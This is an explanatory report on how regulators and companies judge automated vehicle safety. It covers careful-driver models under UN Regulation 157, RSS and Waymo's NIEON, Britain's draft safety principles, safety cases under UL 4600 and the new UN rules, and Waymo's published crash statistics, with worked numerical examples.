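The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Some situations have their own rules, including a time-to-collision formula for cut-ins similar to the one in EU law. In other situations, the system must limit the risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. As guidance, an appendix models how that driver would respond when another vehicle cuts in, when the vehicle ahead swerves out of the lane and reveals an obstacle, and when the vehicle ahead brakes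 suddenly.

For a cut-in, the model works like this:

| What the driver does | Value | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that the other vehicle is leaving its lane | When it is 0.375 m off its usual line | Japanese research |
| Judges the risk | 0.4 seconds | Japanese driving simulator |
| Starts to brake | 0.75 seconds later | Common Japanese data |
| Reaches full braking of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 0.6 seconds later | American and Japanese experiments |

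As in the EU's cut-in formula, the time the brakes take to build up counts as half, here 0.3 seconds. If v is the difference in speed in meters per second, the driver avoids a crash when the gap at the start is at least

gap needed = v × (0.4 + 0.75 + 0.3) + v² ÷ (2 × 7.6)

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h and a van moves into its lane at a steady 30 km/h. The car is closing on the van at 5.6 meters per second, so a careful and competent driver needs a gap of about 10 meters to avoid a crash. If the van is 11 meters ahead when it starts to change lanes, a crash is preventable and counts against the automated driving system (ADS). If the van is only 7 meters ahead, the gap shrinks by 6.4 meters before the driver touches the brake, and the car hits the van at almost the full 20 km/h difference. That crash is unpreventable, and the ADS only has to reduce its severity.

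The driver's response time of 1.15 seconds accounts for most of the 10 meters, so it is the most important number in the model, but it is open to dispute. *Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026), a summary of responses to a British call for evidence, reports that some respondents cited 1.6 seconds as the response time that courts consider reasonable for human drivers. At 1.6 seconds, the driver would need 12.6 meters, and the crash at 11 meters would count as unpreventable.

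The result also depends on how the engineer simplifies the event. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) notes that the regulation assumes a particular form for each of its three situations without further consideration. The van in the example kept a steady speed, but if it braked at 3 meters per second squared while moving over, the model driver would hit it even from 11 meters.

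### Drivers who brake earlier

The 2021 model classes a cut-in as dangerous only when the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and then brakes as hard as it can. But careful drivers usually slow down gently when they see trouble ahead.

*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes the fuzzy safety model as braking early and comfortably to avoid extreme action later. "Fuzzy" refers to fuzzy logic, which treats danger as a matter of degree, so the model can brake a little when a situation is slightly dangerous and harder as it gets worse. The current version of Regulation 157 includes this model alongside the original one.

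The two models can disagree about whether a crash was preventable, even one that most people would call easy to avoid. Suppose a car is doing 60 km/h beside a stationary queue, and a van pulls out 60 meters ahead at 5 km/h. The time to collision is 3.9 seconds. A driver who starts to brake after one second needs only 2.6 meters per second squared, about a third of full braking, so the crash is preventable under the model that assumes early, gentle braking. Under the 2-second rule, the driver waits until the time to collision falls to 2 seconds, when 31 meters remain. Even if this driver has already judged the risk and needs only the 0.75 seconds to start braking, the car hits the van at about 12 km/h, so the crash counts as unpreventable.

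A fixed 2-second mark is too early when the speeds are similar. If the van is only 10 km/h slower, the mark comes at a gap of 5.6 meters, where light braking is enough, but the 2021 model brakes with full force. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) found the careful-driver model overly conservative because it often braked early even when the difference in speed was small.

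Neither model closely matches real drivers. Researchers simulated both in 38 cut-ins where American drivers had narrowly avoided a crash. The 2021 model generally braked later than the drivers had and crashed in some of the cases, while the fuzzy model generally braked much earlier. An ADS that only equaled the 2021 model could therefore crash in situations where ordinary drivers did not, which would fall short of what "competent and careful" suggests.

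### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In the 2017 paper that proposed a limit of one death per billion hours, Mobileye's engineers took a different approach called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for driving with due care. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that a driver who allowed for the worst that others might do could never drive, so the law requires people to allow only for what is reasonable. RSS turns this into formulas. A car must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must be cautious where it can't see, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

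If the car behind does not speed up while its driver is responding, the safe following distance is

safe distance = v × ρ + v² ÷ (2b) − u² ÷ (2B)

where v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, ρ is the response time, b is the braking expected of the car behind and B is the hardest braking expected of the vehicle ahead. With illustrative values of 0.75 seconds, 4 m/s² and 8 m/s², the car at 50 km/h should be about 30 meters behind the van at 30 km/h. A van that cuts in 9 meters ahead has therefore cut in recklessly, and RSS holds it responsible for creating the danger. But the car must still respond properly, and whether that would have prevented a crash depends on the values chosen:

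| Driver | Response time | Braking | Gap needed | Crash from 9 meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157 (2021) | 1.15 s | 7.6 m/s², after a build-up | 10.1 m | Unpreventable |
| RSS, quick response | 0.75 s | 4 m/s² | 8.0 m | Preventable |
| RSS, slower response | 1.0 s | 4 m/s² | 9.4 m | Unpreventable |

Changing a timing value in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) by a quarter of a second can reverse its result. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) presents the adjustable values as an advantage, because regulators can set them to match local expectations and decide how to balance safety against usefulness. But a manufacturer that picks the values also decides which crashes count against it.

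Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is better at assigning blame than at predicting harm. Nobody would crash if everyone followed its rules, but *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to assume that every driver will follow them.

### Waymo's ideal driver

Waymo published its own model, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), in 2022. It represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted.

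NIEON's response time depends on how quickly events depart from what the driver expected. An analyst marks the moment when the scene first contradicts that expectation and the moment when the contradiction becomes obvious. The longer the interval, the longer the driver takes to respond. The danger is obvious almost at once when the car ahead brakes hard, but when an oncoming car drifts slowly across the center line, the driver needs time to realize that it isn't coming back. Waymo fitted the model to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes in which the drivers were looking at the road.

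Waymo then tested NIEON on reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. In simulation, the company replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, first with NIEON and then with its own ADS. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the ADS avoided 75%. Waymo estimated that NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and the ADS by 93%.

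These results are more impressive than outperforming average drivers would be, because NIEON is better than any real person. But Waymo built the model, ran the simulations and published the results. The gap between 62.5% and 75% is one crash in eight, and the set contained at most a few dozen crashes, so the gap could be due to luck. The test also used only crashes that human drivers had been in, so it could not reveal situations that Waymo's software handles worse than people do.

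Waymo's cars have since driven tens of millions of miles without a driver, and the main studies compare their crash rates with those of ordinary drivers, not NIEON. In 2026 the British government noted that one operator compares its system with an "ideal human driver", which it said "may resemble" a careful and competent driver under some definitions. It cautioned that its evidence on the safety of deployed cars came from a single operator and might not hold for others.

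### Britain's self-driving test

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 became law on May 20, 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The transport secretary must authorize a car before it can drive itself in Great Britain without a human monitoring it. To be authorized, the car must meet a legal standard called the "self-driving test", which requires that it be designed to travel autonomously and be capable of doing so safely and legally.

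The transport secretary must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles when judging what is safe. The Act requires the government to write these principles with two aims. Authorized vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and they should make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

The draft statement in the Department for Transport's consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (June 17, 2026), sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. The department argues that this is already a higher standard than average driving, and that a stricter one would go beyond the UN rules and delay the benefits of the technology.

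The draft defines the careful and competent driver by behavior. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipating hazards, being predictable, and responding safely to the emergency services. Two of the principles would also restrict the evidence a company can use. A vehicle should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, so lower risk for passengers could not justify a large increase in risk for cyclists. Any comparison with human drivers should involve similar places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

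Examiners already judge human drivers by their behavior, and two authorities are adapting the examiners' methods. Britain's driving test agency has worked with the country's vehicle approval agency to turn the examiners' framework into a list of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to start training as a driving examiner. This definition is much easier to picture than a crash rate and covers far more of city driving than three motorway situations.

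However, the department then assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. An examiner can infer this about a person, because someone who stops for one pedestrian will almost certainly recognize the next. Software may not. At Mcity, for example, Autoware froze only when another car was in one particular position.

### The case for a number

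The department had asked for evidence in the summer of 2025 and received 80 responses, 65 of them from organizations. Some respondents thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard for machines that don't get tired, and expected the public to demand more. One suggestion was a quantitative standard, such as being ten times safer than human drivers. Others thought "careful and competent" was realistic and warned that a higher standard would raise costs and slow deployment. Industry respondents said nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one.

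In its consultation document, the department considered two numerical standards for self-driving cars: having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or matching the safest drivers, defined as a set percentage of all drivers. It rejected both for now. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces' records have been unreliable. Crash figures also arrive too late, because the transport secretary must decide before the cars have driven at scale.

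The arithmetic supports the department on timing. Fifteen cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover about 550,000 miles in a year. At the American rate, human drivers would have about 0.3 injury crashes over that distance, so a year without one would provide almost no evidence about how safe the cars are.

But the same argument doesn't rule out applying a numerical standard after authorization. The Act already requires the transport secretary to report every year on whether the fleet is meeting both aims, which is impossible without some comparison with human drivers. The department could publish the benchmark and margin now, and apply them once the fleet had driven far enough. Companies would then know the standard in advance, and the department could not choose a convenient one after seeing the results.

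Members of the public who discussed the phrase "careful and competent" in government workshops found it ambiguous but were moderately positive about it, more so once they understood that it meant better than average. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* calls it the legal benchmark for human driving, but a few respondents to the 2025 call for evidence objected that case law contains no absolute standard to copy.

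The consultation closed on September 9, 2026. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the industry association ITS UK supported the draft as a sensible foundation. The statement was still a draft in December 2026, and Parliament must approve it before it can take effect. The government expects the wider legal framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

### Passenger pilots before the standard is final

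Companies don't have to wait for that framework to carry passengers. On May 15, 2026, Britain opened a permit scheme for automated passenger services, which allows trials with or without a safety driver. Uber and the British company Wayve instead used an older licensing system. According to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026), they began charging for rides in London on September 3 in cars with private hire licenses, which legally require a licensed driver in the driver's seat. At that point, no operator had completed even the first stage of the new permit process in London.

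*Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Transport for London, the city's transport authority, approved up to 15 vehicles for the companies' one-year trial. The person behind the wheel remains responsible for the car throughout, so the trial can measure how often that person has to step in, but not how the car would manage alone.

A driverless service in London needs a government permit and TfL's consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide but had given no date for it. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's complex streets. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, blames the delay on disputes within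 TfL, technical problems and a power struggle at City Hall. TfL may also consider congestion and local transport policy, so it could refuse a service even if its cars drive as well as a careful human.

### What a driver model leaves out

City driving depends heavily on courtesy and anticipation. A careful driver slows down on seeing a ball roll into the road, or lets a bus pull out even when it has no right of way. The 2021 model in Regulation 157 applies only after another vehicle has begun to create a hazard, and it covers only roads without pedestrians. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, criticize virtual tests more generally for concentrating on collision avoidance and neglecting overall driving quality. They propose scoring behavior both in single scenarios and in aggregate, using the same framework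 before and after deployment. Examiners can already judge some aspects of driving quality, but they may disagree about whether a car was being courteous or just slow.

Critics also object that no real driver is free of mistakes. This objection is weaker if the model is only a benchmark, since a regulator may reasonably expect a machine to match a person at their best. But the benchmark is hard to check fully. Engineers can compare the model's braking with recordings of attentive drivers, as Waymo did, but they can't check its overall crash rate because no group of people is always attentive.

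The most serious gap in driver models is errors that only machines make. A driver model can establish whether a person would have avoided a particular crash, but the list of crashes comes from human experience. For the 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco, a calculation of response time and braking distance could determine whether a careful driver would have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but it doesn't cover dragging someone after the impact. Respondents to the British call for evidence raised similar concerns, writing that a fleet may be consistently wrong in the same situation and that a car may not recognize that it has misunderstood what is happening.

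Defenders of driver models can reply that no authority relies on them alone. Under Regulation 157, the maker must also analyze how its system could fail, and the authority must simulate a fault in at least one component and check how the car reacts. But the authority does not test several faults at once, and a camera with no fault can still miss a pedestrian in the dark. To find errors like that, an authority has to examine the maker's wider evidence about how the system was designed and tested.

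## How does a safety case work when the law sets no number?

When the law sets no maximum rate of crashes or deaths, a company proposes its own limit in its safety case and argues that its vehicle stays within that limit. The authority judges both the limit and the evidence. The UN rules of June 2026 work this way.

### One branch of a safety case

A safety case starts with a broad claim, for example that a driverless taxi poses no unreasonable risk in a particular city. The company divides it into narrower claims until each is narrow enough to support with tests or analysis. Engineers often draw the result as a tree, though some write it as an essay, according to *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) includes templates for "defeaters", reasons why an argument might be wrong.

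The table shows one branch for an invented taxi.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The taxi causes no more than 100 deaths per billion hours in its operational design domain (ODD) |
| Sub-claim | Pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles account for no more than 50 of those deaths |
| Argument | The taxi slows down beside parked vehicles, notices the pedestrian in time and then stops. Noticing and stopping each fail at most once in 100,000 encounters, and at most one collision in 20 is fatal |
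| Evidence | Street recordings, replayed sensor data, simulation, and track tests with dummies |
| Remaining doubt | A parked car can hide a child completely, and the recordings contain few children |
| Indicator in service | How often the taxi notices such a pedestrian more than half a second late |

The limit of 100 deaths per billion hours is half the death rate of American city driving at 20 miles per hour. In the company's recordings, a pedestrian steps out like this once every 20 hours, which makes 50 million encounters in a billion hours. If noticing and stopping each fail once in 100,000 encounters, the taxi hits a pedestrian in one of every 50,000. That produces 1,000 collisions and 50 deaths, so the sub-claim holds if every number is right, and an assessor can challenge each number separately.

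The figure for noticing pedestrians in time is the hardest to prove. By the zero-failure formula, the company needs 300,000 encounters without a late detection, which would take 6 million hours to collect on real streets. It will therefore rely mostly on replayed recordings and simulation, and the authority has to decide whether to trust the simulation results.

The doubt about children could invalidate the whole case. Suppose one in ten of these pedestrians is a child, and the taxi fails to notice one child in 5,000 in time. Deaths in this branch would rise from 50 to about 98 per billion hours. If the other branches reach their combined limit of 50, the total is 148 and the top claim is false, although the taxi still kills fewer people than average human drivers do.

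The indicator should reveal this long before the death rate does. A thousand taxis driving 20 hours a day would meet about 1,000 of these pedestrians daily. Suppose the safety case predicts that the taxis will notice one in 1,000 more than half a second late, which is usually still soon enough to stop. That makes 30 late detections a month. If the fleet logs 60, the company knows within weeks that something is wrong, whereas even at the higher death rate this branch would produce only about one death every 17 months. But if a taxi never notices a pedestrian and passes without hitting them, it logs nothing, so someone also has to check a sample of the recordings independently.

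### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous products from the American safety organization Underwriters Laboratories and the company Edge Case Research. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) explains that it provides criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable. It doesn't tell companies how to design or test a vehicle, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls it "explicitly non-prescriptive" about the overall design process.

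The standard is more specific about some of the claims. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined a draft of the standard, reports that a company claiming its vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough must show at least how often the vehicle misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. Both figures are necessary because a taxi could avoid missing anyone by braking for every shadow. But an average can hide the most important failures. The invented taxi fails to notice about 3 in 100,000 pedestrians in time overall, but 20 in 100,000 children.

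UL 4600 also contains long lists of prompts to help engineers consider unusual conditions they might otherwise forget. It strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards instead of judging each one alone.

UL 4600 doesn't say how large that total may be. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes the standard's definition of "safe" as having an acceptable remaining risk "as defined by the safety case", and points out that this leaves the definition to the writers of the safety case. A company could therefore follow the standard carefully and still choose a limit that the public would reject.

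### What the UN rules require

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted matching technical requirements in two legal forms, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both cover Level 3 and higher automation, and Regulation No. 185 applies to buses and trucks as well as cars.

The UN's draft global technical regulation requires an automated driving system (ADS) to be free of unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, quotes several of the driving requirements, including that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and that the ADS must aim to reduce the severity of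 any collision it can't avoid. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft.

The manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning the processes by which it finds and reduces risks from development until the vehicle leaves service. Internal and external auditors must check it periodically. A summary of draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs lists what the authority should look for in the company's safety policy:

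- principles and objectives
- recognition of the risks of its work
- an organizational structure for safety
- evidence of commitment
- ways to involve staff in a safety culture

A company could satisfy every item in the audit without knowing that its taxis fail to detect children. The audit is more useful for checking how the company responds once someone finds out, such as whether an engineer who sees the number of late detections double can get the fleet stopped.

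Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and road tests. The authority can demand further tests or demonstrations, and draft guidance posted on GlobalAutoRegs allows it to run its own tests inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the system is designed for. Another proposal for the guidance would require a manufacturer whose automated driving system helped cause a collision during testing to explain the cause and show that it had fixed the problem before approval. California's mileage rule doesn't require this.

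The draft guidance is less demanding about how much testing is enough. To show that its tests cover the ODD, a manufacturer can refer to the operating environment, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules, but according to a footnote, none of these can reliably show coverage alone. For tests of how the ADS responds when it can't continue normally, the European Commission removed references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size from its revised text, which instead encourages manufacturers to justify their number of scenarios. However well a manufacturer justifies using 50 scenarios, passing all 50 would still be compatible with a failure rate of 6%.

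For the taxi, the safety case would have to link the claim about hidden pedestrians to the tests behind it, and the authority would examine whether those tests support the claim.

### Monitoring after approval

Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to revise their hazard analysis. In the example, the company would have to revisit the branch of its safety case on hidden pedestrians once late detections doubled. The vehicles must also store safety-relevant data, which investigators can use to check the company's account.

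Safety assessment of vehicles already in use is the least developed part of the system. In April 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* described it as "conceptual, not yet operational." Authorities and manufacturers still have to work out which indicators are reliable.

In October 2026, the European Commission presented one attempt, which is summarized on GlobalAutoRegs. It tested whether simple measurements could distinguish crashes from normal driving, using a dataset of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that, given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the measurement would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88%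 of the time.

Because crashes are so rare, even an indicator that flags most of them can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an indicator flags 80% of the stretches of driving that contain a crash and 20% of those that don't, and one stretch in 10,000 contains a crash. It would raise about 2,500 false alarms for every crash it caught. A company could still track whether the number of alarms rose after a software update. Each branch of a safety case needs its own indicator, though, because measuring the distance to the vehicle ahead would not reveal a problem with how the car handles children behind parked cars.

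A taxi service may also be run by a company other than the manufacturer. The British research organization TRL proposes in its *Safety Monitoring Framework* that the manufacturer write a manual specifying what the operator must monitor. The operator would then set out its duties in a separate safety case for the deployment. This would help with faults that depend on local conditions, such as a street where delivery vans always block the view of a school gate.

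### One set of requirements, two legal forms

Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement among countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals. The GTR falls under a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States.

| | Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of members | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
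| Who judges the safety case | A type-approval authority | An assessor, depending on national law |
| Do other members have to accept the result? | Yes, if they apply the regulation | No |
| Legal force | Binding on members that apply it | None until a country puts it into its own law |
| Start | January 30, 2027, unless too many members object | Established on June 24, 2026 |

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes global technical regulations (GTRs) as non-binding templates. A member that voted for one must begin its national process for adopting it, but may adopt only parts of it and may set stricter rules. If the member can't adopt the GTR, it must explain why to the UN, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

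UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the regulation would take effect in about a month, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives members six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do so. The 1958 agreement has 62 members, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), so that would take 13 objections. This is unlikely, since more than half the members voted in June, all in favor.

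No authority can therefore issue an approval under Regulation No. 185 before the end of January 2027. China has moved fastest on the GTR. Its mandatory standard came five weeks after the vote, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that new vehicle types will have to meet it from July 2027 and existing types from July 2028. China's industry ministry had promised more detailed technical requirements than the GTR contains, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

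The United States voted for the GTR but has no binding national rule based on it. Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the text into its regulations. American vehicle safety standards must by law be specific and objective, so that a manufacturer can test its own vehicle and certify that it passes. A duty to argue convincingly that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk doesn't fit that system. Instead, on July 31, 2026, NHTSA began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. Comments are due by July 31, 2027.

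Mutual recognition saves manufacturers from repeating the approval process in every country, but it also means that one authority's judgment affects other countries. At a drafting session in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' expertise would also apply to countries that only accept approvals granted elsewhere. The British representative answered that they would apply only to the authority granting the approval. A manufacturer could therefore look for the most lenient competent authority, and a country that would have rejected its safety case might have to accept the vehicle.

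### Why the drafters avoided fixed tests

According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case, and monitoring and reporting than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The carmakers' association OICA welcomed the rules as a bridge between the two agreements, which have different certification systems.

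This choice is understandable because the rules cover such a range of vehicles. A fixed test with a pedestrian at a crosswalk is useful for a city taxi but nearly irrelevant to a truck that drives only on motorways. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of vehicle safety quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), praised the rules for favoring no particular technology or use. A fixed test also covers only the dangers its designers thought of, whereas a manufacturer must add a newly discovered hazard to its safety case.

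Defenders of safety cases also argue that companies judged by a single number may improve the number without making the car safer. California's disengagement ratio had this weakness. A limit on deaths is harder to manipulate, but no authority can directly check before deployment whether a company's cars will meet it.

These are good arguments against relying on a number alone, but they don't show that the law should set none. A legislature could set the top claim at 100 deaths per billion hours and let each company decide how to prove it. The company would still have to write a safety case and look for new hazards, but it couldn't decide how many deaths were acceptable.

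### Who chooses the yardstick?

The UN rules' standard of a competent and careful driver is supposed to limit the manufacturer's freedom. But GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a proposal under which manufacturers would determine and apply this standard themselves and explain how they do so. They could use a model of a driver, a description of good driving behavior or several methods together, and "no single approach is presumed better".

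The choice of which human drivers to compare against can decide whether a self-driving taxi passes. Suppose average drivers in the taxi's city cause 200 deaths per billion hours, and sober, attentive drivers would cause 120. A taxi that causes 148 would pass only if compared with average drivers. The guidance would have manufacturers select and interpret data on human drivers appropriately, so an authority could object if a company included drunk drivers in its comparison. But nobody has measured the rate for sober, attentive drivers, and a company that estimated it at 150 instead of 120 would pass. Two authorities could also accept different estimates, although each would have to recognize the other's approvals.

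The rules are vague partly on purpose, because roads and driving habits differ between countries. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind them, told the news agency AFP that "this regulation is not a compromise on safety". Whether he is right depends on what the first authorities accept. They could settle this by publishing the benchmark they used for each approval, which later applicants would have to meet.

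### Can an authority judge the argument?

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and San Francisco's transportation authority doubted that California had enough staff to read them properly. The engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposed that companies submit a safety case report containing the argument and the main evidence. A shorter report would save time, but a fault may lie in a detail that the company considered too minor to include. For the taxi, that detail might be the number of children in the recordings. An authority that accepts a shorter report should therefore pick a few branches of the argument at random and trace each one to the raw data.

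Gaps in the rules make the assessor's job harder. In September 2026, Britain submitted a paper, summarized on GlobalAutoRegs, identifying requirements in Regulation No. 185 that had no matching assessment instructions and assessment instructions that had no matching requirement. Two authorities could interpret these gaps differently, and a group set up to discuss how to apply the rules first met only in October.

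Japan raised a deeper problem with "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting sensor data to deciding how to drive. The taxi's safety case gives separate failure rates for detecting a pedestrian and for stopping. An end-to-end model may have no separate detection step to check. The company could still count collisions, and 150,000 simulated encounters without one would support the limit of one in 50,000. But if the car hit someone, engineers would struggle to find the cause, and therefore to show that they had fixed it.

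Secrecy limits how much outsiders can help. Manufacturers often publish reports about their general approach to safety, but an independent engineer can't use them to check a particular claim. Companies have a legitimate reason to protect their software and sensor designs, but a much weaker one to hide the top claim, the benchmark and the indicators, which wouldn't help a competitor copy the car. If the taxi company published its prediction of 30 late detections a month and the monthly count, anyone could see when the prediction failed.

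### Do safety cases catch faults?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases make products safer. A company that finds a fault while writing its safety case will usually fix it without telling anyone, so outsiders can't count how often this happens. They also rarely have two similar products to compare, one with a safety case and one without.

A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a recently completed safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. The people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because of its long service record, and the independent adviser had failed to check their work properly. A driverless taxi company with millions of uneventful miles could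 easily make the same assumption.

The Nimrod case shows that a bad safety case can give false reassurance, not that the method is useless. It also suggests that an independent review does little good if the reviewer only confirms that the document is complete. Independent statistical testing, as used in Britain's nuclear industry, can contradict the company's argument with new evidence, which rereading the argument can't provide.

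Regulators could also test the reviewers by giving several teams of assessors the safety case for a system with a known fault and counting how many teams find it. One example is the software that froze at a roundabout on the University of Michigan's test track. Researchers discovered that fault by running the software in randomized traffic.

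## What do the crash records of driverless fleets show?

Waymo is the only company that publishes enough about its mileage for outsiders to work out how often its driverless cars crash. The company reports that over 271 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. An independent study of about 50 million of those miles also found far fewer crashes, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how the analyst calculates the human crash rate.

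### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove with nobody in the driver's seat through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars were in about 183 crashes in which anyone reported an injury. Human drivers would have been in about 1,024 over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 or so expected of human drivers. They were also in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle.

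The table below breaks down the injury crashes by type. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human figures as exact, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
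| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier one | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Nearly half of the remaining crashes are front-to-rear, and in most of these another driver probably ran into the Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were also rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars, but that result is based on 13 crashes and could be due to chance.

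The results by city are less straightforward:

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 62–78% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 87–93% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 55–74% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 71–92% |
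| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 74–95% |

Waymo's crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are fairly close, but the human benchmark is 2.7 times as high in San Francisco. That difference in benchmarks explains most of why Waymo appears to do much better in San Francisco.

### How the human benchmark is built

To estimate the crash rate of human drivers, Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage for the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways and all vehicles except passenger vehicles. It counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves, which is the sound comparison for a fleet. It then makes two further adjustments, both of which raise the human rate.

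One adjustment to the human benchmark is for location. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's center and two in its suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles in the center. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo drives 80% of its miles in the center, it should be compared with human drivers who do the same, which raises the benchmark to 5.2.

The other correction is for crashes that nobody reported. According to a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Some correction is reasonable, because Waymo has to report every injury anyone alleges. But the 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction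 for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so underreporting by human drivers in those categories would make Waymo look worse than it is.

Some differences remain because nobody has the data to remove them. Human drivers crash more often late at night, but the mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust the benchmark for the hours its taxis work. It also can't remove drunk or distracted drivers from the benchmark.

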